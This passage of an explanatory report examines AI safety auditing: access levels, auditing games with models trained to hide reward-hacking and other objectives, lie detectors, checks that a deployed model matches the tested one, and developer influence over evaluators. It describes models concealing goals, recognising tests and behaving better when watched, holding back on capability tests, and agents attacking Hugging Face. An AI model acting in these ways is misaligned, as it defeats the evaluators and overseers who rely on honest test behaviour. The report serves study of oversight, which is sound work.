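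These arguments are about what access makes possible. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal states are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from the access they recommend, whatever the security risk to developers.

### The case for black-box audits

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) is a reply by Cathy O'Neil, who writes that blog and audits algorithms for companies and regulators. She calls all five points wrong, although for three of them she accepts the fact and denies that it matters. She thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. Finding the cause is a job for whoever fixes it, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest, because they might look only for problems they could fix. O'Neil also has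 little patience with explanations of how an algorithm "thinks". If it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care what its reasoning looks like.

O'Neil's strongest objection is to the claim that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. She uses all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated actual people, which largely removes the mismatch between testing and use. But someone has to hand over those records, and sometimes a regulator has to insist. The records are a form of outside-the-box access, so her audits are not purely black-box.

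Companies have used a similar argument to resist scrutiny. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

O'Neil is right about harms that are common, measurable and already happening, such as a health-care algorithm that treats black patients worse than white ones. An auditor can establish such harm from outcomes, and the patients have a grievance whatever the cause. Casper and colleagues are right about three other cases, all of which arise in SecureBio's work on biological weapons: models that nobody has used yet, failures so rare and serious that it would be reckless to wait for them to appear in the records, and abilities that a different prompt or further training might bring out.

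*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) supports part of this division with an experiment. The researchers varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing power the auditor had, represented by the size of the auditor's detection program. In one task, they trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers and estimated how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups of people. With a reasonably large detector, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while adding access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is calculated entirely from the model's outputs.

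In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the yes-or-no answers, however many queries it made. It did better when it could also see the model's internal calculations, which are harder to fake.

### The 2025 auditing exercise

A model can have behaviours that queries do not reveal, and evaluators with deeper access may still miss them. Researchers can estimate how much the access helps by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to look for it.

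In an exercise of this kind in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective (getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward). Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to querying the model through an interface did not. Both accounts are second-hand, though Marks is a co-author of *AuditBench*.

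The result fits what Casper and colleagues would predict, but four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the team with the least access would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. Researchers usually want the probability of such a coincidence to be below 5%. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The weights and the training data were also provided together, so the outcome doesn't show which of them helped. A team that finds the objective by searching the training data learns nothing about whether white-box tools work. The exercise shows that people can find an objective that a model's creators trained it to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that a team with only black-box access could not have done so.

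### Larger comparisons

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of flattering the user, and trained them not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

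With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which required only black-box access, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many different passages of plain text, and the target continued each one without the usual chat format. The next two tools, with 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to generate varied prompts. When the investigator had to use the same three techniques without this help, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it rarely used them well. It had the same access to the target in both cases, so the improvement came from better elicitation.

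White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with the more effective training against confession. One tool, which altered a model's internal states to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

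For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some behaviours were much easier to find with one kind of access. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this. A black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the imagined users kept claiming to work there.

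These results are better evidence than those from four human teams, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* read or adjusted a model's internal states, but the investigator could not retrain the model or search its training data, two of the main things that deeper access allows. The white-box output was also too long and noisy for the investigator to use without heavy filtering, and a more capable investigator might make better use of it.

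*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust some apparent successes of white-box tools, because an evaluator might have learned the same thing by asking the model. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying hidden rules to ten facts. Some models explained their rules truthfully, others gave no explanation, and the rest gave a confident false one. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

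When the models were truthful, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, tools that traced a decision back to the facts behind it improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other well-known tools gave no reliable benefit, including the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate calculations into words.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that any such tool, even with perfect use, can raise the evaluator's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the model's answers and explanations already provide. If those answers and explanations already reveal the model's rule, I is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy. A real evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a model's explanations are truthful, so they have to check them against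 further decisions before relying on them.

Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection, this time on four full-sized language models. They scored their detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the model's last internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A detector with access to that last layer scored 0.92 after training on only 100 conversations, slightly better than a detector without access that was trained on 3,000.

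But those detectors looked for the kind of lie the researchers had trained them on. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on familiar lies and only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, they did no better than guessing for two of the models. An evaluator who is looking for an unknown form of deception has to catch new kinds of lie, and more access sometimes made the detectors worse at this.

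The results of all the comparisons that rely on planted behaviours may also depend on how the researchers planted them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a different method that used pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had lost some of their general conversational ability, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from that of the model they were built on. Retraining reversed much of both changes. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but damage to the models may partly explain the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*.

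*AuditBench* may have the opposite problem. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal states, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually in ordinary training.

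## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Sheshadri and colleagues knew which models their investigator was questioning because they had built all 56. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually sends prompts to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer about which model answers. After release, the public has to trust the developer in the same way, and a safety result is useful to them only if the system they use resembles the one that passed the test.

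### What can differ

A deployed AI system is a model plus other software. The developer writes hidden instructions (the system prompt) that come before the user's message. The developer can also put filters in front of the model, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and limit how much computation it uses for reasoning before it answers. The developer can change any of this, or update the model's weights, after an evaluator has finished.

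Companies can save money by changing how they produce each answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or reusing the answer to a similar question. A customer who sees only the text can't detect any of these if the company does it rarely enough.

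Many differences between the tested and released versions are legitimate. SecureBio needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that did not refuse, and few people would want OpenAI to give that version to everyone. A developer that learns of a fault from a pre-release test should fix it, even though this changes the model that was tested. It is much harder to defend testing one version and releasing another without making the difference clear, as Meta did when it entered a version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. A reasonable standard is that the developer tells the evaluator what differs, so that the evaluator can judge which results still apply.

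That judgement depends on what the evaluator measured. If they measured a model's hacking ability with the filters off and plenty of computation, the public version can probably do no more than the tested one, so the score is still a cautious estimate. If the developer later allows more computation per answer or adds a tool, the old score may be too low. A refusal rate measured with the filters on is a poor guide to a service that runs without them. Anthropic's contractor traffic, for example, ran without filters, apparently by accident.

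Researchers who study social media have had similar trouble. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies gave researchers data with errors that undermined their published work.

### Comparing samples of answers

An evaluator can look for a change by giving two systems the same prompts and testing whether their answers come from the same probability distribution. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a statistical test for this purpose.

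The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and from the service they want to check. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of one). If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should agree about as often as two answers from the same set. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

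MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the reference copy, z and z′ are answers from the service, k counts the matching positions, and E is an average over pairs. The evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time to see how large a value chance alone could produce.

In simulations with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source. It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation, but better than expected at detecting further training. When Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages.

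Tests in summer 2024 covered 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

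A failed check does not show that a company deceived anyone, because a mistake in the settings that control randomness can also change the distribution. The larger problem was disclosure. Only two of the nine companies mentioned changes that would affect the answers. One of the two, Together.ai, disclosed quantisation but passed every check, so either it did not quantise those models or the test missed it. (Percy Liang co-founded Together. The researchers declared this and wrote that they had shared no results with any provider before publication.)

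*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known commercial models. At one, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on sets of mathematics and science questions, and a separate fingerprinting method gave broadly similar results. But the researchers warned against treating a pass as proof that a service provides the model it claims to, because the test compares only the answers in the sample.

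The formula for the MMD shows why a company's occasional substitutions could go undetected. If the company sends a share w of requests to another model and answers the rest with the model it claims to use, the MMD is only w² times as large as it would be if the company had replaced the model completely. Substituting one answer in ten makes the MMD 100 times smaller, so the evaluator needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the change.

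Meta's published weights gave Gao and colleagues a reference copy, but outsiders have no such copy of a private model like GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could save the answers from a pre-release test and repeat the prompts after the launch. Different answers might show that something had changed, but the cause could be a new filter or system prompt rather than a new model, and the evaluator would have to ask the developer which it was.

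### When the developer can adapt after the audit

Repeating old prompts has a further weakness, because the developer has already seen them. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied what an auditor can establish about a company that exploits this. The company may switch models after the audit, but the new model must give the same answer to every question the auditor has asked. Otherwise, the auditor could expose the switch by asking again.

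In their example, the auditor wants to know the difference between two groups of people in the share who get a "yes". Many possible models would give the answers the auditor has seen, and the difference between the groups varies from one model to another. Godinot and colleagues measure the auditor's remaining uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any two of those models. They call this the diameter. If the company's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, then:

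diameter = 2 − (a + b)

where a and b are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has tried. With no queries the diameter is 2, because the difference between the groups could be anything from −1 to 1. After the auditor has tried a tenth of all possible inputs in each group, it is still 1.8.

The formula depends on how many questions the auditor asks from each group, not which ones, because a fully flexible model's answer to one question doesn't constrain its answer to another. No strategy for choosing questions can therefore give a better guarantee than picking the same number from each group at random.

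The theorem assumes that decisions are yes-or-no, that the set of inputs is finite, and that the auditor knows which group each input belongs to. It also assumes that the company's answers during the audit come from the model it is running. Godinot and colleagues extended the result to somewhat less flexible models, which can fit any limited set of audited answers and still make few errors elsewhere. In experiments with four simple types of model on three datasets, the auditor's uncertainty generally increased with the model's flexibility.

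Chatbots don't meet these assumptions, because they write text and vary their answers. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary retraining tends to change a model's answers to unrelated prompts, which would make it a clumsy way to cheat. But a company could cheat without retraining by storing the audited prompts with their approved answers and using whatever model it liked for everything else.

The obvious remedy is for evaluators to keep asking new questions after release. These questions have to look like ordinary use, or the company could treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. The podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) calls the task of making safety evaluations resistant to deception the "Volkswagen problem".

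### Cryptographic proof

A developer could also prove which model produced an answer. The evidence might come from trusted hardware, other people repeating the computation, statistical fingerprints or a cryptographic proof. According to *Sable* (2026), only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check this at any later time without the weights, relying only on cryptographic assumptions.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed attaching zkSNARKs to test results so that a reader could confirm that a particular model had earned a published score. A zkSNARK is a short cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about the secret data behind it. In the same year, Gao and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs too slow for large language models. One earlier system had taken 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image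 classifier.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, and can't later substitute other weights that match it. For each answer, the developer generates a proof that the committed weights produce this text from this prompt, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. An evaluator could ask for proofs during a pre-release test and again from the public service. If both sets match the same commitment, the weights are the same.

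Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the time and computation required. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes and covered roughly 16 million requests. One graphics processor could prove about 110 tokens a second, and a customer with an ordinary 24-thread processor needed 17 seconds to check the 19-megabyte proof of a 1,024-token request. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still used 70 to 95 times as much processor time as a standard program processing the same text.

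After receiving a large number of answers, an evaluator could pick 300 at random and ask the developer to prove only those. If all 300 proofs were valid, the evaluator could use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the answers came from a different model. Checking the proofs would take about 85 minutes. A comparison of samples would probably miss a substitution that rare.

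FlashProve can't yet prove which model is answering in a commercial chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain. It also applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and chooses its words without randomness, whereas commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and some random choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point computation matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest company could therefore fail the exact check on its own replies.

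Researchers disagree about whether to change the service or the proof. *Sable* requires the service to run exactly the whole-number function that the proof covers, because an approximate check establishes something different. Song would leave the service unchanged and check random pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding errors. If a fraction s of the pieces are bad, k random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − s)^k.

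Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is bad. A company could skip just under half of it in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks per answer instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much checking. Song argues that the default is enough for realistic cheating, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the computation for that answer bad. This is plausible for companies trying to save money, but a company that wanted to mislead a safety evaluator might change only a few important answers. The design is also far from commercial scale. One of its main demonstrations took 450 seconds to generate a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

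Hardware attestation avoids most of this work. A secure processor records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a key from the chip's manufacturer. Song objects that the customer then has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain chips. Repeating the computation is simpler still, but whoever does it needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to generate the original answer. A customer has none of these, though an embedded evaluator might.

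Each method covers only the parts of the system that the developer has committed to or that the hardware has recorded. If the commitment contains only the weights, the developer can still change the hidden instructions or the filters. Song's design includes hidden instructions but not external classifiers, so it could not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

A valid proof also does not show how the developer chose the model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters by hand from searching through many models and presenting the one that looks best. An auditor with the code and training data could find the edit, but could miss the selection even after using them to retrain the chosen model, unless the developer had registered its plans in advance. Proof of the model's identity also cannot show that the test was good. A developer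 could prove that the right model answered every question on a virology test that had little to do with making a weapon.

### Models that recognise a test

The tested and deployed systems can be identical and still behave differently if the model recognises tests, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. This can happen without anyone intending it. A test may contain clues, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing and rewarded for good behaviour in similar scenarios may behave better when those clues are present. A cryptographic proof that the same model was used would still be valid if the model answered well in the test and badly after release.

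This makes a clean result less informative. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test prompts, never fails on those, and fails on the rest as often as it would in real use. Only the unrecognised prompts provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r)n). With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03% if the model recognises none of the prompts, 0.15% if it recognises 80% and 3% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit on failures in real use.

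The share r is hard to measure. An evaluator can count how often the model writes in its chain of thought that it might be in a test, but the model may recognise a test without writing this down, especially if its training discouraged such remarks. The evaluator can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which may overstate how often it considers the question during a task.

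Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. To find out, an evaluator can run the same scenario with and without the suspicious details and compare the failure rates. This tests only the clues the evaluator has thought of. With white-box access, the evaluator could try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognition, but altering internal states can distort a model's answers in other ways, as it did in *AuditBench*.

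A model may also hold back on a capability test that it recognises, which is one more reason to treat the score as a lower bound. Bad behaviour in a test is hard to interpret too, because the model may have treated an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and might have behaved well with a real user.

Prompts from real conversations should contain fewer clues than invented ones, which gives evaluators another reason to want the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI holds.

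## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluator

OpenAI decides whether outsiders may study those conversations, and developers make most of the other decisions about outside testing. They choose the evaluator, draft the contract, set the dates, often review the report, and decide whether to invite the evaluator back. A developer can influence the findings at any of these stages without asking anyone to change the report.

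### Selection, contracts and time

An evaluator who wants more access than an ordinary customer needs an invitation from the developer, unless the developer publishes the model's weights. Among the past assessments listed on METR's *Featured Research* page, only assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement, and the Chinese developers of those models publish their weights.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which employees the team speaks to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, still thought in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company had picked well. But a developer can benefit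 from choosing even among good evaluators, because it can give each one a question on which the developer expects to do well.

The contract determines what the evaluator can publish. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators must get written approval before they publish research done under the agreement. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt allows researchers to freely publish results from the publicly released version of a model. Under the same excerpt, most other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret.

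Under terms like these, an evaluator could wait for the launch, repeat its tests on the public model and publish the results without asking the developer. It could not do this with a variant that has no guardrails, because the public never gets access to one. The developer therefore has the most control over the tests that reveal the most about a model's abilities.

Time limits can also affect the conclusions. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Even then they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents,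 whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI extended the visit, and the researchers praised the access they eventually got, so the original two days look more like poor planning than concealment. But a short deadline can still soften a report, as editing can, because a careful evaluator will omit or hedge a suspicion they didn't have time to confirm.

### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

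METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is the best-documented case of these pressures affecting a finished report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

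No company had the right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some of its reports for approval. But each company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left. The option to withdraw also gave the four that stayed some bargaining power, since METR would have lost much of its evidence if one of them had left.

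The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without a note. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though a regulator with limited staff would probably have found these the most useful part of the report.

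METR volunteered most of this in a footnote, which also said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. This reliance had influenced the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions, such as how often to object to redactions. In some cases, METR had left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

METR admits only to dropping claims that were both weak and marginal, so a well-supported criticism should have survived. But if it was more willing to keep equally weak claims that flattered a company, the report would still favour the companies, even if every sentence in it were true.

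METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises. The companies had no veto over the report, and the details they removed had supported METR's main claims, so restoring them would only have strengthened its case. METR also considered the pilot an excellent step towards a repeatable method, though it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Readers have to take METR's word about the missing details, but METR probably wasn't trying to hide the companies' influence, since it included that footnote.

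### Disputes over publication

A developer's power to veto an evaluator's findings can matter even if the developer never uses it. METR (2026) published its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had approved the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential information and leave METR's judgements about risk alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

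In September 2026 both of METR's main partners promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

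Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

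The two sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies don't refute much of their account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights in some cases. A company that gives up approval of a full text can still keep control of the passages that matter. On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters reported that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

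SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and still needs permission to publish, but Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio an obvious incentive to be lenient, though nothing suggests that it has affected the review. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

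Evaluators may also worry about whether developers will invite other evaluators in future. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, though they said that, redactions aside, OpenAI's review removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that a harsh report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. This motive is more public-spirited than wanting repeat business, but it can have the same effect on the text.

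### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and called the stated grounds a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three fired researchers urged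 the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise of embedded evaluators.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement at length.

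OpenAI has not publicly described what the three did, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private. Still, a vague accusation is hard to rebut, and it leaves other employees guessing about what they may say to an evaluator. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. The request is modest and would help whichever side is right.

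Under the November agreement with Apollo Research, an employee's remarks are also hard to publish. Apollo can use them only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee gets something wrong, but interviews are good for finding spoken warnings that nobody wrote down, and the rule makes those difficult to report.

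### Donations, fees and public money

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals. It also receives some public money, including funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and rejects donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its rules used to be looser. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from some AI company employees as long as these made up less than half of its funding.

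Developers still give METR a lot of free tokens, which let it run their models without paying. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. If a developer withdrew the tokens, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer experiments.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that donations don't make evaluators independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all these organisations. He asks how the public would feel about a similar arrangement involving BP and Shell.

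Bak-Coleman's comparison is a fair challenge to how independent the field looks, but it doesn't establish whether donors would push findings to be milder or more alarming. Donors with shares in AI companies might prefer mild reports, but much of the money comes from people who fear a catastrophe and might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman has not shown that either preference changed a finding.

Bak-Coleman is more persuasive about staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that the checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has a question on whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. The question doesn't cover people who have just left or are about to join. He cites METR's own disclosure that one evaluator on its autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, which METR could accurately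 leave out by answering "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Fees tie evaluators to developers more directly. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, regardless of their results, though some decline. Epoch AI charges partners who commission its research at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising them. Before accepting such work, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything publishable. It also discloses the sponsorship.

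Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. A large commercial firm can hire quickly and doesn't depend on donors. But Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, which a harsh evaluation could put at risk. A promise not to tie the evaluation fee to the results would not address this, because the money at stake is in other contracts.

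More than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The Faculty arrangement looks doubtful by that standard, depending on what counts as significant. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding even if their conclusions are unwelcome. Many signatories work for evaluators that would gain from these terms, and a ban on other business would exclude some of their commercial rivals. The concern is still sound. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose or paid them and other inspectors rechecked their work.

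Government institutes don't need donors or fees, but they do need political support, sometimes from more than one government. The Trump administration blocked UK AISI from receiving American models for early safety testing until October 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. UK AISI's secure budget from the British government did not prevent this.

None of these models has closed the gap in resources between developers and evaluators, and developers can also hire their evaluators' staff. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and six people from METR now work inside Anthropic. Jasmine Wang, while still at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition on slowing AI development were 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Barnes has said that fundraising limits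 METR's hiring because AI companies offer such high pay.

### The developers' case for restrictions

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and an evaluator who sees this information may also work for the competitor. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR held non-public information from four rival companies at once. A description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a model exploit it. Some records contain customers' data or legal advice, and a report on biological risks may include details that nobody should publish.

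Confidentiality can also encourage cooperation, because as long as testing is voluntary, a company that fears leaks can share less. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and valuable for them to share technical details in confidence. It also saw a benefit in trying out methods before adding the burden of formal oversight. A demand for full publication in 2025 might well have resulted in no deep assessments.

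These reasons support redacting specific technical details, but they rarely justify hiding that a redaction exists, since a note that something is missing reveals little of commercial value. When the evidence is sensitive, as much of it was in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator should at least be able to dispute a redaction in public.

Security is a good reason to delay a report until the developer has fixed a vulnerability. OpenAI included time for fixes among the principles it published in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay needs a deadline, or a company could suppress a finding by leaving the vulnerability unfixed. Developers also have good reason to check a draft for factual errors, but they need only the right to comment to do that. If the evaluator still disagrees after hearing an objection, it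 should be able to publish both views.

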